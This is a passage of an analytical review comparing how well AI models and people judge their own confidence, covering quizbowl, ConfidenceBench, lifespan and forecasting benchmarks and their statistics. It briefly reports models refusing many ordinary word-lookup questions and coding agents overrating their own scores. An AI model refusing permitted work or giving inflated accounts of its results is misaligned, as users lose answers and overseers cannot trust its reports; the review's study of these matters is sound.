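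The paper inconsistently describes 1 − hₜ as the proportion of people who have not yet answered correctly, but calculates hₜ by dividing correct buzzes by all buzzes so far. Taken literally, this formula would set hₜ to 1 after a single correct early buzz and remove that clue from the score, even if sixteen teams still did not know the answer.

A more basic problem is that CalScore does not reward honest confidence. If a guess has a chance q of being right, stating confidence c contributes c × (2q − 1) on average, before the human weighting. With q at 0.3, an honest 30% contributes −0.12, while 0% contributes nothing. With q at 0.7, 70% contributes 0.28, while 100% contributes 0.40. The best strategy is therefore to state 0% when q is below 0.5 and 100% when it is above, whereas the Brier score is best on average when c equals q.

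A model that always stated 0% would get a CalScore of 0.5. All six models that Sung and colleagues scored did worse, from 0.588 for GPT-4's stated confidence to 0.921 for Llama 2's token probabilities. They also did worse with the human weighting than without it, which the researchers take as a sign that models fall short of people. But the weighting mostly discounts late clues, where models do best, so it would worsen the score of any judge who improves as the clues get easier. CalScore also can't directly compare people with models, because the players never stated their confidence.

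### Questions written to fool GPT-3.5

The main objection to GRACE is to how its questions were written. The writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after each sentence they wrote. They were told to keep the model from answering correctly before the second-to-last sentence, and the researchers encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. But most people were supposed to know the answer by the end.

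Such a procedure can make even a well-calibrated judge look overconfident. A quiz of questions like "What is the capital of Australia?", chosen because many people confidently answer Sydney, would do the same to people. GPT-3.5 did not play in the matches, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o come from the same company and probably make some of the same confident mistakes. Sung and colleagues try to separate calibration from accuracy by comparing buzzes on right guesses and wrong guesses independently. This doesn't answer the objection, because the writers selected clues for misplaced confidence as well as for difficulty.

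The procedure was adopted because existing questions had become too easy. On an earlier set written to trick computers, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time after only 60% of the clues. The researchers also wanted the questions to be clear to people, so that errors would come from the model's limitations rather than from ambiguous wording. The procedure makes sense if the aim is to find mistakes that models make and people don't. Players noticed some striking ones, such as a model answering "Fermat's Little Theorem" to a question about the treatise *Philosophical Investigations*. But the procedure also makes GRACE weak evidence about whether models or people are better calibrated on questions not designed to fool either.

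### Two hundred private questions

ConfidenceBench has 200 multiple-choice questions with four options each, written by hand and kept private so that they don't end up in training data. There are 50 in each of four categories:

- spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone turns over a mug with a hole in it
- high-precision mathematics, where one rounding error leads to a wrong option
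- word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter of a Harry Potter book
- unknowable questions, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026

Each model answered every question three times and gave each answer a probability from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 25 as a random guess. Guessing at random and always stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

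The table shows the four best judges and the five models that did worse than that. The "constant" column gives the Brier score that a judge with the same accuracy would get by stating that accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Judge | Accuracy | Brier score | Constant | ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
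| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.6% | 0.227 | 0.239 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

The top three Brier scores are practically equal, but accuracy and confidence ratings contributed differently to each. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy, but its confidence ratings improved its score by only 28% over the constant. Claude's ratings improved its score by 44%, and the human tester's by about 50%. The tester also had the lowest ECE. On these figures, the tester was less accurate than either model but at least as good at judging which answers to trust.

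Much of the tester's advantage may have come from recognising the category. The tester got 92% of the spatial questions right, 88% of the mathematical ones, 56% of the word lookups and 28% of the unknowable ones. These figures average 66%, not the 70.5% that ffrench-Constant and colleagues report, so there is an error somewhere. Stating 66% confidence on every question would score 0.224. Stating each category's accuracy as the confidence for all its questions would score 0.157, which accounts for more than half of the difference between 0.224 and the tester's 0.105.

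All five models were right more than half the time, so falling short of the 0.1875 baseline does not mean that a model knew less than a random guesser. A random guesser who admits to guessing avoids large penalties, while a model that is often right but nearly certain every time is penalized heavily for its errors. Only Flash-Lite and Sonnet 4 did clearly worse than the constant, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out even with it.

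### Questions nobody could look up

Somebody in Madrid presumably knows what colour the kiosk was, so the uncertainty is epistemic. But a model that has never seen the fact can't reduce that uncertainty, much like someone guessing the colour of a ball in a closed hand. The unknowable category tests whether a judge recognises this and states about 25% confidence.

The better models recognised it but were underconfident. According to ffrench-Constant and colleagues, they stated 25% confidence on questions that they answered correctly far more than a quarter of the time. The researchers regard this as preferable to overconfidence in most uses. The penalty is also small, since a model that was right 45% of the time and always stated 25% would add 0.04 to its average Brier score on these questions.

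If models can beat chance, the questions aren't strictly unknowable. The author wrote the wrong options by hand, and some colours are more plausible for a kiosk than others. A model may pick a more plausible option without recognising that this improves its odds. The human tester's 14 correct answers out of 50 were close to the 12.5 expected from guessing, so the tester's slight underconfidence in this category could easily be luck.

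### One volunteer and one minute

ConfidenceBench tested a single human volunteer, who answered all 200 questions in one session with internet access and exactly one minute for each. Another volunteer might have done much better or worse, and there is no way to estimate how much. The same person's score would also vary with the questions. For someone who always guessed and stated 25% confidence, the score would have a standard deviation of 0.015 across sets of 200 questions, several times the 0.002 difference between the tester and the top models.

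Internet access also lets the tester base their confidence on whether a search succeeded. A tester who finds the right page of Harry Potter within a minute knows the word, and otherwise knows that they are guessing. The paper mentions no search tool for the models, which apparently had to recall the word from training. Several models from OpenAI and Google refused to answer many of these questions, mostly for copyright reasons, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%. The time limit, however, puts the tester at a disadvantage, because a minute is short for a calculation with several steps.

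An earlier version of the benchmark put its human tester far ahead of the models. In early 2025 its website, *Confidence Bench*, listed the tester at 397 points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at −574, GPT-4o at −2,038 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at −3,714, and described people as "still decisively better". The models have improved since then, but the test has also changed. The old version had 100 questions and a harsher scale. A right answer with full confidence earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 100, so answering with full confidence raised the expected score only if the answer had more than a 91% chance of being right. The size of the old gap therefore can't be compared with the near tie in Brier scores.

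### More recent models

Tests of models from the second half of 2026 have no human comparison group, but they show whether overconfidence persists. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the author of a single story, paper, comment or review. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), agents answered questions from evidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one.

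| Task and model | Mean confidence | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naming authors: Claude Fable 5.2 | 17.5% | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |
| Answering from clean evidence: Claude Fable 5 | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.5% | 83% |
| Open conjectures: GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |

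Overconfidence is no longer universal. The Claude models were underconfident about authors, and Fable 5 was only slightly overconfident on clean evidence, though its overconfidence grew to about 8 points when the evidence was buried. GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer from clean evidence a confidence in the top band, 90% to 100%, so users have little basis for picking out the wrong ones.

The conjectures give the most extreme result, but the selection exaggerates it. The model chose problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, which favours problems it had overestimated. The error of 51 percentage points is still large. Stating 10.3% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.092 instead of 0.351.

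Some Claude models overrate their own work. In *AgentTime* (2026), coding agents estimated their scores on a programming benchmark. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, while the newer Opus 5 usually underrated itself by more than 10. The difference between the Claude models may be partly because Opus 4.8 gave its estimate in the same turn as the work and Opus 5 in a separate one. Opus 5 also overrated itself badly on one task, as did GPT-5.6 Sol. Both recognised that the work had gone badly but still guessed around 70%, when their real scores were 7% and 14.5% respectively.

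### Volunteers, quiz players and a single tester

Claude Sonnet had a smaller calibration error than Cash and colleagues' paid volunteers in both quizzes. Quiz players used their buzzers better than GPT-4, and a volunteer with a browser roughly tied with the best models of early 2026. These comparisons involved different people, but also different models, questions and measures, so differences between the people can't explain the whole disagreement.

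GRACE offers the best evidence that the result of comparing people with models depends on which people are tested, because strong and weak teams faced the same questions. The top quarter of teams clearly outplayed GPT-4, but not all teams did. In the tournament at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), one team won 5.5 of its 7 games and another won none. Sung and colleagues conclude that differences in human skill can greatly affect such comparisons.

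Quizbowl players also have unusual advantages in making confidence judgments. For years they have lost points whenever they buzzed too early, and a moderator has told them at once whether they were right, which is practice that paid volunteers don't get. A quizbowl team also combines specialists, so the player who buzzes on a literature clue is often the one who knows literature, whereas the model has to answer everything itself.

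Models can now answer more questions correctly than even these players. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) reports that the quizbowl researchers' system recently answered 70% of a set of questions correctly, while people answered about 55% correctly. Jordan Boyd-Graber, who leads the project, still considers AI overconfident.

Other researchers choose people by profession or track record. *SciPredict* (2026) asks scientists to predict the results of experiments in their own subfield and collects the same confidence ratings from them as from 15 models. Forecasting studies often use superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The right comparison group depends on the decision. Someone choosing between their own answer and a chatbot's needs a comparison with people like themselves, while a laboratory deciding whether a model can replace a specialist's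 judgment needs a comparison with specialists.

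## Predicting lifespans and world events

Luck affects most of the calibration figures so far, because researchers compared stated confidence with a limited number of right and wrong answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by asking models about lifespans, where official statistics give the true probability that a guess is right. ForecastBench, a continuing test of predictions about world events, can't remove luck, but it compares models mainly with superforecasters rather than ordinary volunteers.

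### Working out the true probability

Each question in LifeEval, a test by Michael and colleagues, gives an American's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Nobody can know when a particular person will die, but a life table shows how often a guess would be right for many people of the same sex and age. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* applies 2022 death rates to 100,000 newborn boys and 100,000 newborn girls and lists how many would still be alive at each birthday.

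The paper's sample question is about a man who has reached 25. The sample answer is a guess of 78, with 35% confidence that it is within five years. The guess counts as right if he dies aged 73 to 83. In the life table, 97,963 of the boys reach 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84, so the true probability is

(64,379 − 35,557) / 97,963 = 0.294

The stated 35% is therefore almost 6 points too high. In general, if L(x) is the number still alive at age x, a guess of k with a radius of r has the probability

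P = (L(k − r) − L(k + r + 1)) / L(a)

for a person who has reached age a, as long as k − r is not below a.

The 35% confidence would have been justified if the guess had been better. Men aged 25 die at 76 on average, but the most common ages at death are in the mid-eighties because early deaths pull the average down.

| Radius | Chance with a guess of 78 | Best guess | Chance with the best guess |
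| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 8.1% | 85 | 9.9% |
| 5 years | 29.4% | 85 | 34.7% |
| 10 years | 54.7% | 83 | 58.8% |
| 20 years | 85.8% | 77 | 86.0% |

Michael and colleagues define a question's difficulty as one minus the chance that the best guess is right. This lets them vary difficulty without changing the subject or wording. Across all questions, the best possible average score was 56.8%. Ten of the 11 models scored between 53.0% and 54.5%, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 48.4%. Because the models were nearly equal in skill, skill can't explain much of the difference in their calibration.

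### Overconfident on hard questions, underconfident on easy ones

With a radius of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was only 9.6%. With a radius of 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. Average confidence thus rose by 46 points, while the true probability rose by 82.

People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. No people took LifeEval, though, so we can compare only the direction of the errors, not whether people would have done better or worse than the models on these questions.

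Michael and colleagues favour an explanation psychologists developed for people, that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. Suppose half the questions in a quiz are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A judge correctly identifies which kind a question is three times in four. Of the questions that seem easy, three quarters are easy and one quarter hard, so the judge gets 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of them right. The judge is perfectly calibrated if they state 70% confidence for these questions and 30% for those that seem hard.

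But if an experimenter sorts the same answers by true difficulty, the judge looks biased. On the easy questions, average confidence is 0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%, which is 30 points too low. On the hard ones it is 40%, which is 30 points too high. Imperfect information about how hard each question is can therefore produce a hard-easy effect by itself, without any general tendency toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

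This explanation fits LifeEval less well than it fits an ordinary quiz. The question states the radius, so a model does not have to guess whether it is facing a hard version. The noisy judge in the example also has an ECE of zero, while several models had large ECEs. In the clearest case, Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly fell as the questions got harder, so its overconfidence rose almost one for one with difficulty. Its stated confidence averaged about 80%, while its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. Random noise alone would not produce this failure to respond to difficulty.

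### Reasoning models and chat models

Five of the models were reasoning models, which their makers say work through a problem at length before answering. The other six were ordinary chat models.

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True probability of the guesses | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
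| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| Confidence values that were multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

In the fifth row, a value of 0 would mean that confidence fell as much as the true probability did, and a value of 1 would mean that it did not fall at all. The reasoning models' values were much closer to 0. Their guesses were hardly better than the chat models', so their advantage was almost entirely in the confidence they stated.

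Some of the models may have memorized the life tables from their training data. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 check the models' written reasoning for specific figures from the tables. It found strong evidence of them in about 71% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 and in half of those from OpenAI's o3, but in almost none from GPT-4o or the Claude models. If a model recalls the table and does the arithmetic correctly, its confidence is justified, but the test then measures recall and arithmetic more than its ability to judge what it doesn't know.

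Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides the best evidence that a model can do well without the tables. On the 692 responses in which the check found no sign of the tables, its ECE was 0.037 and its overconfidence rose by 0.18 per unit of difficulty. GPT-4o, a chat model with a similar number of such responses, had an ECE of 0.084 and a rise of 0.60. Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and o3 each had fewer than 50 such responses, too few for firm conclusions.

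Michael and colleagues also gave the same models five existing sets of questions. The table averages the results of all 11.

| Question set | Right | Mean confidence | Overconfidence, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School science (SciQ) | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading passages from the SAT, a college entrance exam | 94% | 82% | −12 |
| True-or-false trivia (BoolQ) | 82% | 92% | 10 |
| Logic puzzles from the LSAT, a law school entrance exam | 59% | 84% | 25 |
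| Rating supplied answers (HaluEval) | 52% | 69% | 17 |

The easier sets again produced underconfidence and the harder ones overconfidence. The paper reports overall confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. Weighting its published results by number of questions, including LifeEval, gives about 81% and 72%, but confidence exceeds accuracy by nine points either way.

The average for the logic puzzles combines two very different groups of models. Four models got at least 95% right, and seven got between 29% and 45%. GPT-4o was right on 36% and stated 86% confidence, while o3 was right on 97% and stated 82%. As the hard-easy effect predicts, the weak group was overconfident and the strong group underconfident, although three of the four strong models were close to calibrated. The groups did not match the division into chat and reasoning models, since Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers class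 as a chat model, was in the strong group and both Claude reasoning models were in the weak one. The advantage of "reasoning" models on LifeEval may therefore partly reflect which companies' models had that label.

HaluEval differs from the rest because the researchers supplied the answers, about half of them false, and told each model that it had written them. Every model's accuracy was therefore 52%. Average stated confidence was 54% for OpenAI's o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

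### How ForecastBench compares people with models

Every two weeks, ForecastBench publishes 500 yes-or-no questions about the future. Half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data. One example is whether Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain swimming record in a month. The other half are market questions, which come from sites where people bet on events or publish forecasts. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Forecasters state the probability of "yes", so a forecast of 20% amounts to 80% confidence in "no".

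Thirty-nine superforecasters took part once, in July 2024, while current models answer later questions. A Brier score depends heavily on how predictable the questions are, so the organisers subtract an estimate of difficulty from each score. For a dataset question, they estimate difficulty from the results of the forecasters who answered it. For a market question, they use the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due.

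Dominus (2026) reproduces the calculation in *The Copier Line*, a reanalysis of the benchmark's public data. By August 2026, 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had an outcome. On these, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. A negative score means they beat the market.

Since March 2026, the organisers have published the results as a Brier Index:

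Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier)

Perfect forecasts score 100 on the index, and stating 50% every time scores 50. To convert an adjusted score back into an ordinary Brier score, the organisers add the market's average error over all market questions. In August this was 0.0769, which gave the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.0596 and an index of 100 × (1 − √0.0596) = 75.6. Their index had been 80.3 in April. Their forecasts had not changed, but the market's error was larger on the newer questions, which raised the amount the organisers add. Index values from different months are therefore not comparable.

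### From a clear gap to likely parity

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that superforecasters ranked first in October 2025, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081. The best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and the older GPT-4 scored 0.131. The median forecast of the general public ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier, when it was ahead of every model.

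These were single models that answered from a prompt, without searching for news. When the organisers opened the benchmark to outside teams, larger systems overtook them. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds describe the two that led in early 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. Each was 0.017 behind the superforecasters. One, from xAI, averaged eight forecasts from a preview of the Grok 4.20 model, which had a web search and a programming tool. The other, from the start-up Cassi, broke each question into smaller ones, searched for recent news, collected forecasts from o3 and GPT-5, and had another model combine them. If the result differed a lot from the market price, a model reviewed it. This review improved the score by almost 0.01.

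In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, Cassi's latest system, was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By August, its index on these questions was 76.6, and the superforecasters' was 75.6. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, puts general models like ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised ones, and says AI is probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

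As with the football predictions, "statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute's test of Cassi against the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so it did not detect a difference. But the intervals that Dominus calculates for their scores on market questions are wide. Combined, they are consistent with anything from a lead of about 0.03 for Cassi to a lead of about 0.02 for the superforecasters, which is about the size of GPT-4.5's overall deficit in October 2025. The institute writes that the results fit parity better than they fit AI superiority.

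### A human baseline from 2024

The sharpest criticism comes from Good Judgment, a company with a commercial interest because it employs superforecasters and sells their forecasts. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares constantly improving systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked mostly alone, although research has found that teams forecast better than individuals. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they also faced many questions under severe time pressure. Their score may therefore understate how well superforecasters can forecast.

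The organisers list the age of the human forecasts among their caveats and agree that the comparison rests on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. To support the extrapolation, they tested the difficulty adjustment on simulated forecasters whose true ranking they knew. Dominus reports that the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with that ranking, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the 57 human questions were an unusually favourable mixture of easy and hard ones, and found that correcting for the mixture changed the superforecasters' score by only 0.0006.

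However, a simulation can't show how the superforecasters of 2024 would have handled the events of 2026. The organisers planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026 but do not appear to have published any results by early December. Good Judgment expects another one-off round to have the same weakness as the first, and would prefer a contest in which both sides keep updating their forecasts.

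Good Judgment also argues that the questions favour machines. Dataset questions reward looking up records and calculating how often something has happened before, as do some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also quotes a survey respondent who pointed out that, with enough AI entries, one will pass the human score by chance. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking that covers only dataset questions. A month later, three of them had fallen below the superforecasters. By July, 17 entries ranked above them, which is harder to attribute to chance.

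A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by repeatedly scoring a team of professional forecasters against a team of AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat the ten best systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system in the 2026 contest.

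Good Judgment's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* replies that these professionals are not superforecasters, whose method depends on working in teams. Even so, the Metaculus result makes it less likely that the near tie on ForecastBench is due only to its old baseline. AI systems also took first, second and fifth place in an open Metaculus tournament in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who has worked with one of the AI companies, describes such tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests.

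### Copying the market price

Forecasters on ForecastBench's main ranking see each market question with its market price from about ten days before the forecast is due. Markets are usually accurate, so repeating the price earns a good score. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

Dominus calculates that submitting the displayed price every time would give a Brier Index of about 70.9 on the August scale, and that using the price on the due date instead would give about 72.3. The organisers' own test models, most of which have no search or other tools, typically scored 51.5 when they did not see the price, barely better than always stating 50%. When they saw the price they scored 68.1, which is lower than they would have scored by copying it unchanged.

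Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the price when tested alone. Both scored above even the due-date price, so simple copying does not explain either result. But both saw the market prices and may have started from them and improved on them. One superforecaster wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right.

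Good Judgment says it is still unexplored whether the leading systems forecast independently or mostly combine market prices. The organisers have kept a separate ranking of models that do not see the price, which settles the question for those models but not for the top systems. Other tests suggest that the best systems add a little information beyond the market price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench but did slightly worse than the market on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. Averaging the system's forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone, so the system's forecasts must have contained some information that the price lacked.

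*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared four systems with a rule that needs no language model. The rule repeats the market price on market questions and uses past frequencies on dataset questions. It scored 69.9 overall on questions from late 2025. Only Murphy's own system clearly beat it, scoring 73.3, mainly by doing better on the dataset questions. On market questions, no system was significantly better than the market price. The Cassi version in this comparison is older than the one that ranked above the superforecasters in 2026.

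Single models appear to add even less. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) estimates their contribution over 25 rounds at close to zero, with no increase in larger models. It finds that the superforecasters added far more in their one round, but the comparison is weak because that round included only a few dozen market questions.

### The same Brier score from different forecasts

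Parity on ForecastBench means equal Brier scores, which combine calibration with the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose half the events in a set happen. Forecaster X divides them into two equal groups and gives the events in one a 75% chance and those in the other 25%, and these match the shares that happen. X is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.19. Forecaster Y sorts the events much better, so that 90% happen in one group and only 10% in the other, but cautiously states 59% and 41%. Y's Brier score is also 0.19. Correcting Y's caution would improve its score to 0.09, but recalibration could not improve X's score.

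Sorting events also differs from discrimination in the sense used for quizzes. X is 75% confident in every prediction, whether "yes" or "no", and Y is 59% confident. Each therefore has a type 2 AUROC of exactly 0.5, although both sort events better than chance. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%. A forecaster can sort those events well just by recognising which are nearly settled. To compare forecasters with quiz players, researchers would have to convert each forecast into a pick and a confidence in that pick.

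Some recent papers split the Brier scores of models into calibration and resolution, which reflects how well forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. *Foresight Arena* (2026) does so for four forecasting agents and shows that an agent can beat the market through better calibration, better resolution or both. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives the full split for Claude Opus on prediction markets. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) uses a related method to separate bias, information and noise in models trained to forecast. Training on the Brier score mostly added information about the outcomes, while one alternative mostly reduced bias and another made the forecasts noisier.

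These analyses don't include a matching split for superforecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports a Brier score of 0.227 for Claude Opus 4.5 on 300 prediction-market questions, and cites Brier scores of 0.15 to 0.20 and an ECE of 0.03 to 0.05 for superforecasters. It concludes that models lag mainly in calibration, but the human figures come from earlier research on other questions. Harder or less predictable questions could explain the model's worse Brier score, and ECE is also hard to compare across question sets.

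Some direct evidence suggests that models forecast like the cautious Y. Alur and colleagues found that their models pulled forecasts towards 50%, stating perhaps 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%. They corrected this with Platt scaling, which stretches the log-odds of each forecast. Doubling the log-odds, for example, turns 60% into 69% and 90% into 99%. This keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it can improve calibration but not discrimination.

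Other developers have seen less need for such a correction. Cassi's team left it out because they found current models broadly well calibrated, and Murphy found no clear overall gain from it with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

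## Whether the kind of uncertainty explains the mixed results

Cash and colleagues suggest that the kind of uncertainty may explain why chatbots beat people on some tasks and not on others. Some chatbots discriminated significantly worse than people in the sketch game and the two quizzes, where the uncertainty was mainly epistemic, but none did in the football and Oscar studies, where it was mainly aleatory. Cash and colleagues conjecture that people have an advantage on questions whose answers they might know, because mnemonic cues such as ease of recall help them tell good answers from bad ones, and that they lose this advantage on future events, where there is no answer to recall. They call this pattern highly speculative and warn that they ran the epistemic studies later than the aleatory ones.

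### Counting the comparisons

In calibration, the chatbots did better than people in 13 comparisons, equally well in 4 and worse in 7. In discrimination, they did better in 10, equally well in 14 and worse in 4. Many comparisons appear twice, because Cash and colleagues report a pooled and a per-participant AUROC, and in the epistemic studies they also report calibration before and after the task. Each cell below gives the number of better, equal and worse results for the chatbots.

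| Task | Main kind of uncertainty | Calibration | AUROC, pooled | AUROC, per participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Football | aleatory | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 0 |
| Oscars | aleatory | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Sketches | epistemic | 1, 0, 3 | 0, 2, 0 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Trivia | epistemic | 4, 2, 2 | 3, 1, 0 | 3, 1, 0 |
| University | epistemic | 6, 0, 2 | 1, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 3 |
| Total | | 13, 4, 7 | 6, 8, 0 | 4, 6, 4 |

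The chatbots did worse than people in none of the 12 aleatory comparisons and in 11 of the 40 epistemic ones. This difference is not good support for the conjecture, because the chatbots did better than people about equally often for both kinds of uncertainty (5 of 12 and 18 of 40). Seven of the 11 worse results also concern calibration, while the conjecture is about discrimination. Four of those seven come from a single model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

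The other four results are all per-participant AUROCs. One is ChatGPT-4's in the sketch game. The remaining three come from the university quiz, where three chatbots scored below the same human average. That average may be an artifact of pROC's automatic direction setting. If it is, the conjecture depends on one chatbot's result in one game.

Even taken at face value, the pattern could easily be due to chance. Twenty of the 28 discrimination comparisons involve epistemic uncertainty. If four "worse" labels were assigned to the 28 comparisons at random, all four would fall among those 20 about 24% of the time. The comparisons also overlap, which makes such a coincidence even more likely.

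The conjecture also can't explain why the results differed between the two quizzes. Both quizzes involved epistemic uncertainty and had two options per question, and people got 52% right on each. Yet the chatbots did better than people in six of eight discrimination comparisons on the trivia questions and in only one of eight on the university questions.

### Dates, runs and response scales

The football study began in November 2023 and the university quiz ended in March 2025. No version of any chatbot took part in both an aleatory and an epistemic study, and the Claude models, which supplied half the comparisons in the quizzes, made no forecasts. If newer models discriminate better, the later dates should have helped the chatbots in the epistemic studies and made any human advantage there harder to see. But the newer models were not always stronger, since Google's model for the Oscars was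 Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest of its generation, and its model for the sketches and trivia was the smaller and cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash.

The difference in the number of runs is a more serious problem. Cash and colleagues ran each chatbot 9 to 15 times in the aleatory studies, 30 times in the sketch game and 100 times in each quiz. Judging by the published standard deviations, a chatbot's average AUROC had to differ from people's by about 0.06 in football and 0.07 in the Oscars to be statistically significant, while a difference of 0.02 was enough in the university quiz.

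The three gaps in the university quiz were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.04, so none would have counted as a difference in the first two studies. Gemini's average for the Oscars was 0.05 below people's, a larger gap, but with only 15 runs it was labeled "equal". With 100 equally variable runs it would have been labeled "worse", the first such result in the aleatory studies.

Response scales also differed, although football and the two quizzes all used 50% to 100%. People's pooled AUROC on these three tasks was 0.52, 0.50 and 0.52, which gives no sign that epistemic uncertainty helped them. But their accuracy in the quizzes was so close to guessing that they had little chance to show an advantage.

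### The highest AUROC that chance allows

Difficulty also matters because chance limits discrimination, and this limit can be calculated exactly. Suppose answer i has probability pᵢ of being right, and a judge knows all these probabilities. The judge can't do better than to rank the answers by p, since the odds of being right, p / (1 − p), rise with p.

Now take two answers at random, with probabilities p and p′, and call the higher one h and the lower one l. The AUROC counts only pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong. If outcomes are independent, the chances of the two possible cases are

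ranking correct (the answer with h is right, the other wrong): h(1 − l)

ranking incorrect (the answer with l is right, the other wrong): l(1 − h)

Averaged over all pairs, the two chances add up to 2m(1 − m), where m is the mean of p. Subtracting one from the other leaves h − l, which is |p − p′|. The correct cases therefore make up half of the sum plus half of the difference, and dividing by the sum gives

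best AUROC = 1/2 + E|p − p′| / (4m(1 − m))

where E|p − p′| is the average gap between the two probabilities. If every answer has the same chance of being right, the gap is zero and the best AUROC is 0.5. If the judge knows for certain which answers are right, every p is 0 or 1 and the formula gives 1.

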